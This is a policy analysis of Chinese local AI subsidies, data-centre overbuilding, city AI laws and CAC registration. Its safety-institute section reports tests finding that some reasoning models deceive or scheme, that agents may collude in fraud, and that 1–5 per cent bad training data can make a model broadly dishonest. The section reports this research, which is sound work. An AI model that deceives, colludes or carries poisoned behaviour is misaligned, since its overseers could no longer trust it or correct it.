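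Registration conditions are harder to attach to compute vouchers because a company often needs the computing power to train a model it has not built yet. Shenzhen has no such condition. Beijing asked for proof of registration in 2026. Zhuhai's 2025 draft measures offered a higher rate to companies that had registered a generative AI service or a "deep synthesis" algorithm, the kind used for deepfakes.

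| Scheme | Share of the bill and limit (yuan) | Registration with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, compute (2025–26) | 50%, or 60% in a company's first year; 10 million a year | Not required |
| Shenzhen, models (2026) | 30%; normally 1 million, at most 2 million a year | Required |
| Beijing, compute (2026) | 10–50%; 300,000 to 30 million | Proof required |
| E-Town, models (2026) | 50%; 5 million a year | Proof required |
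| Shanghai, compute (2025–26) | 30% from the city, up to 100% with district money | No condition stated |
| Shanghai, models (2025–26) | 50%; 5 million | No condition stated |
| Zhuhai, compute (2025 draft) | 50%; 10 million a year | Raises the share to 60% |

Zhuhai's offer would give a registered company with a 10-million-yuan computing bill 1 million yuan more than an unregistered one. However, the annual limit of 10 million yuan applies at both rates. Companies with bills of 20 million yuan or more would receive the full 10 million whether or not they had registered, so the offer gives the largest users of computing power no extra incentive to register.

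Other local governments reward registration directly, as Hangzhou's Shangcheng district proposed to do. Guizhou pays companies 500,000 yuan for each large model they file with the national authorities, according to China Daily, and Shenzhen's Longgang district promises 2 million yuan for each of the first ten high-performing models to pass. These payments also give local officials a reason to want quick approvals, which would be a problem if they could influence the assessment.

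A few schemes have safety conditions beyond registration. E-Town excludes applicants with a major administrative penalty in the previous three years, so a company that breaks a central rule could lose its subsidy as well as being fined. Nanjing's guide, *2025年度南京市工业和信息化发展专项资金项目（第三批）申报指南* (2025), excludes applicants that have had a major safety accident or seriously broken environmental law. Beijing has a cybersecurity condition and refuses to subsidise hardware that national agencies have called a security risk or advised against using. Shenzhen has a product-safety condition, though it applies to a bonus for robot sales and not to a voucher. If a robot needs a national permit or compulsory certification, it must have it before its maker can claim the bonus.

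Shenzhen's compute vouchers have a weaker condition. Applicants whose projects raise questions of research ethics or technological safety must follow national law and attach any approval it requires. In its March 2026 guide for data centres claiming payment, the bureau added AI to the examples in this clause, alongside clinical and biological research. But the clause only repeats existing duties. The bureau's seven-point checklist for applications, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), has no specific item on safety, only a general one on complete paperwork. Most of the other items cover the applicant's eligibility, the contract's validity and whether the project has already had too much public money.

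Shanghai collects much more technical detail, apparently to prevent fraud. Applicants for compute vouchers list each training run with its start and end times to the second, the type and number of chips, the size of the model and the amount of training data. Reviewers can check any entry against the original computer logs. In the form's worked example, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days and uses 88 per cent of the time it paid for. A regulator of frontier models would want much the same information, since it shows who is training large models and on what scale. However, the notice does not provide for sending this information to a safety regulator, and only companies that apply for a subsidy have to fill in the form.

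### Subsidies as a form of regulation

Cheng and Lim argue that local finance works as regulation because local governments mostly pay AI companies to follow national priorities instead of restricting them. In Guizhou, for example, cheap electricity and land helped attract Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business to a data-centre park that suited the national computing programme. Such cases show that officials design subsidies around national goals, but they do not show what the companies would have done without the money.

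Vouchers illustrate the argument well because their rates vary with what officials want to encourage. Wenzhou (2025) generally pays up to 30 per cent of the bill for computing power based on domestic technology but only 10 per cent for other computing power, which gives companies there a financial reason to choose Chinese chips. Wenzhou's rates serve industrial policy, while the registration conditions in Beijing, Shenzhen and Zhuhai apply the same method to a central government safety rule.

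Vouchers spread the use of AI, as Beijing wants, but they also help cities poach companies from one another, despite the State Council's 2024 ban on direct subsidies for that purpose. *Liaowang*'s sources described some of the computing support as disguised subsidies.

Calling the vouchers a form of regulation also overstates their force. A company can do without one, and the companies with the most advanced models would lose the least by doing so. A start-up may choose where to open its office based on ten million yuan, but that is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. Large developers register mainly because they cannot legally offer a public service in China otherwise. The vouchers probably influence smaller companies more. If Zhuhai adopted its higher rate, researchers could test this by comparing registrations there before and after the change with those in a similar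 city that offered no bonus.

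## Data-centre overbuilding and Beijing's attempts to restrain it

Compute vouchers help companies rent computing power from data centres. Local governments have built much of this capacity, often through companies they own, and many of the new centres are partly empty.

The boom began with Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national plan the NDRC announced in 2021 for ten clusters of data centres in eight regions. Inland provinces with cheap electricity were to process data for the coastal cities. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, the NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese companies also rushed to buy AI chips and needed data centres to house them. Between late 2023 and early 2024, developers announced more than 500 new data-centre projects.

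### Why local governments built too much

Data centres gave officials in poor inland provinces a way to both attract investment and please Beijing. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes local governments competing for these projects with much the same incentives they offered AI companies. Shaanxi was not chosen for the national programme, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of joining later.

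*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the overbuilding to the way officials report their work. The central government wanted computing power that foreign governments could not cut off. Local officials needed something countable to show that they were helping, and a data centre has a budget, a number of racks and an opening ceremony. The companies that might rent the machines care instead about things like reliability and the cost of each task. In this account, the centres are empty because officials carried out the policy too eagerly. This fits the promotion tournament, but fragmented authoritarianism usually describes local interests diluting a central policy rather than carrying it too far.

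Much of the cost falls on local financing platforms, the indebted companies through which local governments borrow. A project manager at a server company told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), that private investors joined in because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing power. Reuters searched government procurement documents and found that state investment in data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state invested another 12.4 billion in 2025 by late July, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang.

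### How much capacity is idle

Warnings of a glut are at least two years old. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported in October 2024 that experts expected one. In March 2025 AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which had found many new centres sitting empty. The available estimates measure different things:

| Period | Estimate | What it covers | Origin |
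|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under 5% used | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre, cited by The Star |
| Early 2025 | Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing resources | Chinese news outlets, cited by AIwire |
| Mid-2025 | 20–30% used | Data centres used for computing | Four Reuters sources, in Malay Mail |
| 2025 | 36.8% used | AI computing, in chip-hours | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, cited by 赛格大道 |
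| 2026 | About 30% used | Average for AI computing centres | Research institute of the server maker Inspur, cited by 赛格大道 |

The academy's estimate is probably the best of these, because it covers a whole year and has a clear basis. Customers used about 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available. The 80 per cent figure is the least reliable. JPMorgan repeated a version of it in 2026 for all Chinese data centres, and *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) objected that this lumped ordinary data centres together with those built for AI.

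The same commentary lists five meanings of "utilisation": whether the racks contain equipment, whether the equipment is switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much training time is productive, and whether the computing earns any money. The reported figure depends heavily on which meaning is used. At one centre in a western city, less than half the rack space was in use and the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent, so the centre delivered less than 15 per cent of its full capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

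Computing power is not plentiful, even though average use of data centres is low. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the chips in its cloud were idle, and large Chinese developers rent computing power abroad. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a report from a research firm that sells industry data, also found overbuilding and high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

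At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, the network executive Zheng Zheng gave three reasons for the mismatch, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Training a model requires large clusters of chips, whereas running one can need only small groups. Machines that are overloaded at peak hours stand idle at other times, and places with cheap electricity have few customers. Many local centres date from 2023 and 2024, when their planners expected heavy demand for training, but most companies wanted to adapt and run existing models instead. Chinese-made chips also remain harder to use than Nvidia's because their software is less mature.

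Some of the idle centres may eventually find customers. Sixth Tone compares them to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s, most of which went unused for years until internet companies needed them. The comparison is generous because AI chips become obsolete much faster than cables.

### More building in 2026

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to National Data Administration figures cited by 赛格大道. In July work began on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, in Gansu province, which is an official hub of the national programme. The same month, a state-owned company in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, pushed ahead with a project of similar size.

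*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that some towns and counties were winning new data centres ahead of major cities. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre. Officials announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, for completion by 2030. That is about two and a half times all the state investment Reuters found in procurement documents nationwide between 2023 and July 2025, so the announcement is better evidence of ambition than of likely spending. *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Guizhou was still expanding in August despite high local debt and limited economic benefits.

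The central government was also planning more centres. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national data-centre network. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. According to The Standard, at least 80 per cent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, but the plan was at an early stage and could change.

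Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had already projected investment of this size, around 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they issued guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. That is about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, while large American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone. The change in who builds and runs the centres may be more important than the sum, since national carriers would take over work that local financing platforms have often done badly.

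China's energy plan for 2026–30, released in late June, gives western provinces another reason to build data centres. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) argues that Beijing now wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where much of this power is wasted.

### The central response

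In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that the NDRC would require developers to have an agreement with a buyer and to meet a minimum rate of use. According to The Strategist, the central government told data centres to reach 60 per cent utilisation and barred large new ones in cities where existing data centres ran below 50 per cent.

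MIIT tried to find customers for the idle machines. In May 2025 it published a plan to connect computing centres across the country (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). A state-run cloud service could then sell spare capacity from many centres at once. But this is technically difficult because the centres use incompatible chips, and some remote ones respond too slowly for tasks that need immediate results.

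At a conference on cities in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that local governments always proposed the same projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). He also warned officials not to make hasty investments and then leave their posts when the debts came due. The Party's main newspaper printed his criticism on its front page. Such public criticism may carry weight with ambitious officials, but Xi left them to decide which projects were excessive.

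It is hard to find an effect of Xi's speech on data centres. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months before late July 2025, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023. Almost all must have been cancelled before the speech, and some probably before the NDRC's review. Local governments were already worried about losing money.

Three months earlier, in April 2025, Xi had given officials a different message when he led a Politburo study session on AI and called for national planning of computing infrastructure. Provincial leaders quickly declared their support, a ritual that Chinese officials call *biaotai*. The Party secretary of Zhejiang promised to "build a new computing power system", according to Lingua Sinica.

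On 29 August 2025, days after the State Council published its AI Plus programme, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition". Provinces were to specialise according to their strengths and resources, Fortune reported. This planning guidance did not specify which part of the AI industry needed restraint. If the guidance discouraged cities from copying one another, the effect was modest. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mentioned AI in their plans for 2026–30, according to a count cited by 赛格大道. The column gives no comparable figure for earlier plans. More cities, 257, mentioned drones and other low-altitude aviation.

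On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The guidelines add a threat to hold officials personally accountable for major losses caused by "blind investment" or by everyone rushing into the same industry. The Party's central economic policy office and the NDRC are to coordinate across regions and monitor progress.

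The guidelines do not define a major loss, assign anyone to investigate one, or state whether an official remains liable after moving to another post. The last omission matters because an empty data centre can keep losing money long after the official who approved it has left. In the same document, the leadership also calls for continued work on Eastern Data, Western Computing and a national computing network. Two months is too short to judge whether local governments have changed course.

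### Has Beijing taken control?

These measures are part of a wider debate about *recentralisation*, the shift of decision-making and discipline back to the centre under Xi. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that rivalry with the United States has driven much of this shift. Local governments could lead as long as China could buy the foreign technology it needed. When American export controls cut off supplies, local subsidies and private companies could not fill the gap, so the Party now "asserts vertical control" over technologies it considers vital, such as semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. Local competition continues in sectors where growth and profits matter more. Bartley therefore prefers a hybrid model to either fragmented authoritarianism or the idea of China as a single coordinated actor.

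Data centres are a demanding test of this argument because they clearly count as advanced computing. If Beijing had taken vertical control of that field, counties and towns would presumably not still be bidding against major cities for new centres at least three years after the shift that Bartley dates to 2022. His argument fits chips better. The reported target of 80 per cent domestic technology is a national decision with an obvious link to American export controls, and the national carriers would take over operations if the June 2026 plan went ahead. But local governments have still chosen many of the sites, offered the subsidies and borrowed the money. The evidence fits a hybrid model, but central and local control are divided more by type of decision within one industry than between strategic and ordinary industries.

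Bartley also treats Xi's July 2025 criticism as part of the tightening caused by rivalry with the United States. But Xi mentioned electric vehicles alongside AI, and reports at the time linked his remarks to falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad. Beijing could have wanted to stop provinces from wasting money on duplicate projects even without American export controls. One of the two documents that Bartley cites for the shift after 2022 also predates it. MIIT issued its data-centre plan in July 2021, more than a year before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

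Taylor and Garlick (2025) offer another alternative, "flexible" authoritarianism, which they developed from research on Chinese foreign policy under Xi. Bartley applies their phrase "bounds of the permissible" to local AI policy, arguing that local governments could compete and pursue their own interests as long as they respected the centre's red lines. The data-centre boom fits this description well. Beijing encouraged building, local officials built more than it wanted, and Xi then signalled that the limits had changed.

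But flexible authoritarianism is hard to disprove, because an empty data centre fits the theory whether Beijing tolerates it (the centre was within the bounds) or punishes someone for it (the bounds have changed). The conditions the NDRC set in 2025 allow a fairer test because they predate the later projects. Researchers could check whether centres that broke ground in 2026 had buyers under contract, and whether existing centres in the same cities were at least half used. If many projects went ahead without meeting the conditions, flexible authoritarianism would look less convincing than the older theory.

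### What the repeated warnings mean

Beijing criticised duplicate investment in July 2025, August 2025 and October 2026. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the first two warnings failed and that the centre has less control than recentralisation implies. Construction time explains little of the new building, because Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and the Qingyang project broke ground a full year after Xi's speech.

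Beijing was also asking for more computing power throughout, which complicates this conclusion. An official in western China who approved a large centre in July 2026 could cite Eastern Data, Western Computing, the new energy plan and the AI Plus programme. The number of new centres is therefore not enough to tell whether officials were ignoring Beijing's warnings or following its other instructions. The NDRC's ban on local participation in small projects may even have worked, since most of the projects reported in 2026 are very large. Reuters' count of cancellations also shows that local governments sometimes stop projects, although financial losses may have persuaded them more than Beijing did.

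The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism, that Beijing has trouble getting local governments to build the right amount when it rewards construction and only occasionally criticises overbuilding. Its repeated warnings would be stronger evidence of weak control if it had wanted construction to stop altogether.

### Waste and safety

The NDRC's conditions concern customers and utilisation, and the October 2026 threat concerns financial losses. None of these measures deals with the safety of AI systems. An official could satisfy all of them by filling a data centre with paying customers, whatever those customers were training. Even if Beijing fully succeeded in disciplining investment, that would not show that it controls the safety of frontier models or driverless cars.

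Beijing's failure to prevent empty data centres is also weak evidence that it would fail to enforce safety rules, even though violations of those rules are harder to detect. Beijing has been paying and praising local governments for building data centres, but it has not encouraged them to let companies skip registration with the CAC.

Overbuilding could still affect safety indirectly. A city with a half-empty data centre and large debts needs tenants, which may make its officials reluctant to upset any AI company willing to move in. However, the data-centre cases include no example of such leniency.

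The October 2026 guidelines address AI risk in a single sentence at the end of the paragraph promoting AI Plus. It calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", in the translation used by Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). Xi had used almost the same words at the April 2025 Politburo session, according to the official summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The sentence in the guidelines names no responsible agency, deadline or penalty. For wasteful investment, by contrast, the leadership named two coordinating bodies and threatened to hold officials accountable.

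A later paragraph, on market regulation, calls for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology, more joint supervision by departments, and fewer on-site inspections, with more reliance on data. The instruction on inspections applies to market regulation in general, and its effect on AI will depend on what data companies have to provide. But a local regulator who visits AI companies less often in 2027 may be following central policy.

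## City AI laws and city-backed safety research

Two Chinese cities passed AI laws four years before those guidelines. Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) passed on 30 August 2022, and Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) followed about three weeks later. Shenzhen describes its law as China's first on the AI industry. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022), Shanghai's was the first at provincial level, a rank Shenzhen does not hold.

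Shenzhen was partly following instructions from Beijing. In October 2020 the Party leadership and the State Council told the city to take the lead in several new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. The official explanation of the law cites this order, so the law is one of the local experiments that Beijing authorises.

### What the laws promote

Both laws mainly promote AI. In Shenzhen's law, 50 of the 73 articles deal with research, infrastructure, new uses for AI and support for companies, and 10 deal with governance. Shanghai's law has 72 articles, 7 of them in its governance chapter.

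Shenzhen's planners must set aside land for AI parks, and its public bodies must be early users of AI products. Shanghai's government may, with approval, buy innovative products without open bidding. It must help leading AI companies with finance, research, recruitment and "market access" so that they can become world-class.

In both cities, the department in charge of AI is also responsible for developing the industry. Shenzhen's industry bureau does the daily work of the city's AI ethics committee and receives reports from people who think a company has broken the law or ethical norms. These complaints therefore go to officials whose main job is to help AI companies grow. MIIT has a similar double role at the national level.

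### What they require and where they relax the rules

| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Assessment in advance and risk warnings | A list of products and services subject to compliance review |
| Low- and medium-risk AI | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards | Disclosure in advance, control afterwards |
| Ethics body | A city committee that also supervises how companies apply ethical norms | An expert committee that drafts guidelines, assesses risks and gives advice |
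| Relaxation | Trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet | A list of minor violations that carry no administrative penalty |
| Penalties | Those in national law | None specified |

Neither law defines "high-risk". Both leave the details of risk grading to later city government measures, which neither city seems to have published. A company therefore cannot tell from the law whether a chatbot with millions of users needs a review.

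Shenzhen's relaxation is narrow. A product with no national or local standard can go on trial only if it is low-risk and meets advanced international standards, and the rule excludes anything that involves national security, the public interest or people's personal safety. A program that sorts invoices could probably qualify under this article, but a driverless taxi could not. The article also does not let the city waive an existing Chinese standard. The local press still emphasised the trials, and Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) opened with them.

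Shanghai's relaxation may matter more for oversight because it concerns acts that are already illegal. City departments can list minor violations that they will not punish, and deal with them through criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings. The law does not restrict the list to breaches of city rules, so it could include breaches of national ones. However, the departments must act "in accordance with the law", and China's national law on administrative penalties already exempts minor violations that cause no harm and are promptly corrected by the offender. Shanghai may just be telling companies in advance how it will use discretion it already had.

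### Could the laws bind a large company?

Shenzhen's law would impose a few duties on a company such as Tencent, which is headquartered there. AI companies must train staff in ethics and safety. Anyone who provides algorithms for public decisions, or for commercial uses that affect the public interest, must explain them in terms the public can understand. Companies must also assess the risks their products pose to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights.

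The risk assessment looks like the most useful of these measures for safety, but the law does not require companies to show the results to anyone. The law also bans harmful practices such as discrimination and price manipulation, but leaves punishment to national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights.

Shanghai has a similar list of bans but otherwise requires less of companies. If an algorithm affects the public interest, the city only encourages the company to submit an evaluation and explain how the algorithm works. But providers of biometric identification, such as face recognition, must have technical safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms, under the supervision of the city's cyberspace office.

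Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that local AI regulations typically repeat existing provisions and promote industry "without introducing new legal norms". This is mostly right about how Shanghai's law has worked so far, although compulsory review of high-risk products would have been a new norm if the city had published the list of those products. The weakness of local regulations has little to do with their legal rank, since Wang and colleagues place them on the same tier as rules from central departments, including the CAC's rules on generative AI.

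Officials have used the promotional parts of these laws. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）*, a list of model uses for AI, cites the city's law as its basis. The city government's AI plan of December 2024, which set a target of more than 100 exaflops of AI computing power by the end of 2025, does too. In Shenzhen, the Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, the source of the office rent subsidies described earlier, cites the Shenzhen law as its basis.

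There seems to be no public record of either city using its law to review, restrict or punish a large AI company. Shanghai does enforce AI rules, but under other legal authority. According to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive*, the city's internet regulator has published figures on its part in a nationwide campaign against AI misconduct. Shanghai's inspectors can therefore act when Beijing asks for results, even though the city seems to have made little use of its own law.

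The cities promised additional oversight and apparently did not complete it. This is not weakened oversight in the sense used here, because they did not waive a central rule. Within about a year, Shanghai had published the list of AI uses it wanted to promote under its law, but more than four years later it does not seem to have published the list of products it wanted to review.

### Companies as co-regulators

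Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, a comparison of the United States and China, argues that companies increasingly regulate alongside governments. Those who see local governments as the weak point in oversight assume that only governments regulate.

In Wu's account, American states lead in regulating AI while the federal government plays a smaller role. China is more centralised, but its local governments have discretion in how they carry out national policy and sometimes develop their own. Wu sees the two countries moving towards a similarly fragmented system from opposite directions. He attributes this to industry self-governance, in which technology companies act as a "co-regulator" alongside central and local authorities.

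Companies have this influence because they supply AI systems and control access to them. They can also play governments off against one another by exploiting the protection local officials give favoured firms and the differences between local rules. Wu adds that governments in some places treat company policies and industry standards as part of the law on who is liable for an AI system.

This influence varies between software, hardware and infrastructure, the three areas into which Wu divides AI governance. Both countries have left software developers and online platforms a good deal of autonomy. Central governments traditionally control hardware more tightly because of its military importance, but global supply chains let companies exploit differences between jurisdictions. Governance of infrastructure, such as data centres, is the most fragmented because it depends on local land and property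 rules.

Wu calls this arrangement *techno-federalism*. Unlike American federalism, which divides powers under a constitution, techno-federalism developed without a plan, and it is often unclear which body is responsible for what. Wu argues that China can have some features of federalism without a federal constitution because informal bargaining between levels of government can also produce local autonomy.

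If the problem is that local governments protect companies, Beijing can put the inspectors under central or provincial control, as it has done with other regulators. This would help less if Wu is right, because the new inspectors would still depend on the company for technical information and perhaps for the standards themselves. Wu's theory also explains some events that have little to do with cities, such as Baidu's lobbying over the 2023 rules on generative AI.

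The city laws partly support Wu. Shenzhen's law lists "enterprise self-governance" among its methods of governing AI and leaves risk assessment to companies. Both cities also want industry associations to help write standards. But "co-regulator" probably overstates the companies' position in China. A company that is legally required to assess its own products is being regulated, even if lightly, and the government can take the task back. This is especially clear in content control, where the CAC's own teams test models.

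The two explanations also overlap, since Wu thinks local protection is one way companies gain influence. Comparing one company's conduct in several cities would help separate them. If the company took more risks where officials were most eager to attract it, local incentives would be the better explanation. If it behaved the same everywhere, its own standards or national rules would matter more.

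### Who backs the safety institutes

Some local governments also support research on AI safety, including the severe risks that central rules barely cover. This support is the best evidence that they are not indifferent to safety, although it is often unclear who funds the research.

The most prominent institution is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls it "government-backed", which could mean money from the city, Beijing or both.

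Beijing's municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. The bureau's main task is industrial development. Its supervision of the institute does not show how much the city pays toward the institute's work.

The city has a second institution, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* reports that the laboratory first appeared publicly at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference, where Beijing announced a group of institutions working on AI safety. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences,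 a national body, leads the laboratory with two universities, so the city's part in it may be fairly small.

Officials in the promotion tournament can earn credit for opening a safety institute, much as they can for opening an industrial park. Strict inspection is harder to earn credit for, and it may upset a local company.

### What the institutes tested

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It starts from three aspects of a possible threat: where someone uses the model, who or what causes the harm, and which of the model's abilities make the harm possible. It then sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes that society should not tolerate.

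These lines divide models into three zones. A green model is suitable for routine use with monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and the makers of a red one must halt its development or release until they have reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to 18 models in July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest came from American and European companies.

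| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

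The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would work together to commit fraud, but did not assign this risk a zone. Newer models tended to score worse on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026 with 13 newer models. Eight were again Chinese, this time from six companies: Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. No DeepSeek model was included.

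The update covered five risks. On deception, the researchers found that a model could become dishonest across many subjects when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was bad. They also found that reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection when AI agents changed their own behaviour by building up memories and tools. A training method for resisting manipulation reduced the shift in models' opinions by up to 62 per cent. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, showed no clear decline in safety when tested on a social network for agents.

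Liu and colleagues did not update the biological and chemical tests. This is a significant gap because the 2025 report was least conclusive about these risks.

Beijing's institutions have also begun to publish tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026), with contributors from Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory, introduced a framework for evaluating frontier risks.

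### Do the findings bind anyone?

The findings do not appear to bind any company. The Shanghai framework calls for a halt if a model enters the red zone, but the zones are the researchers' proposal. Shanghai's AI law does not require companies to submit models to the laboratory or act on its results.

The laboratory could also test six of the eight Chinese models in the 2026 report without the developers' help, because they were open-source. This makes the research more independent, and the laboratory was willing to include MiniMax, a Shanghai company that the city might want to protect. But the models it tested were already available, so its results could not have delayed their release.

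China's national counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes does not fill this gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, whereas Britain and the United States created new government bodies. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the Shanghai laboratory is a member but Beijing-AISI is not. Beijing-AISI's absence may not mean much, since Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench*, helps lead the coalition.

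The research may still influence companies and governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the latest version of the Shanghai framework. In November 2026 Concordia AI published another framework, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of its eight contributors work for the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, whose GLM-4.7 model the Shanghai laboratory had tested. A company that helps write a framework may be more willing to follow it, but this would be the industry self-governance that Wu describes, not enforcement by a city.

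Shanghai could make the laboratory's work binding without waiting for a national law on frontier models. Its 2022 law already allows compulsory review of high-risk products, and the laboratory has the staff and methods to test them. The city would have to publish the missing list of high-risk products, put frontier models on it and require the tests before release. It would also have to accept that some developers might move to a city with fewer requirements.

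## Registering generative AI through provincial offices

Developers must register a chatbot with the CAC before they can legally offer it to the Chinese public, whereas the Shanghai laboratory's red lines are voluntary. The registration requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which scholars and companies helped to soften in 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. The Measures are the most direct central control on AI model developers.

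A company applies to register a generative AI service through its province's cyberspace office. This office has two superiors, like the environmental bureaus that answered to both a ministry hierarchy and a mayor. It handles applications for the national CAC, but it belongs to the provincial Party committee, whose leaders usually want the local AI industry to grow. If local promotion of AI weakens registration, it probably does so at this office.

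### Registration or licence?

Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules give a company ten working days after launch to file, which would make registration little more than a formality.

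In practice, companies have to wait for approval. In 2024, the pseudonymous Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers described two parallel procedures. The ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, officials also required a second, much harder registration and tested the model themselves. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

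Scholars disagreed about whether registration was a formality or a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something closer to a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan. The difference matters for local power because officials who can withhold acceptance can speed up or delay a company's registration, while those who only file documents have little to offer.

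### From self-assessment to approval

The company first tests its own model against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a predecessor from March 2024 had already set out how to do the assessment that Article 17 requires.

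According to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the standard, the company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses anything remotely political. The company also keeps a list of blocked keywords and updates it weekly.

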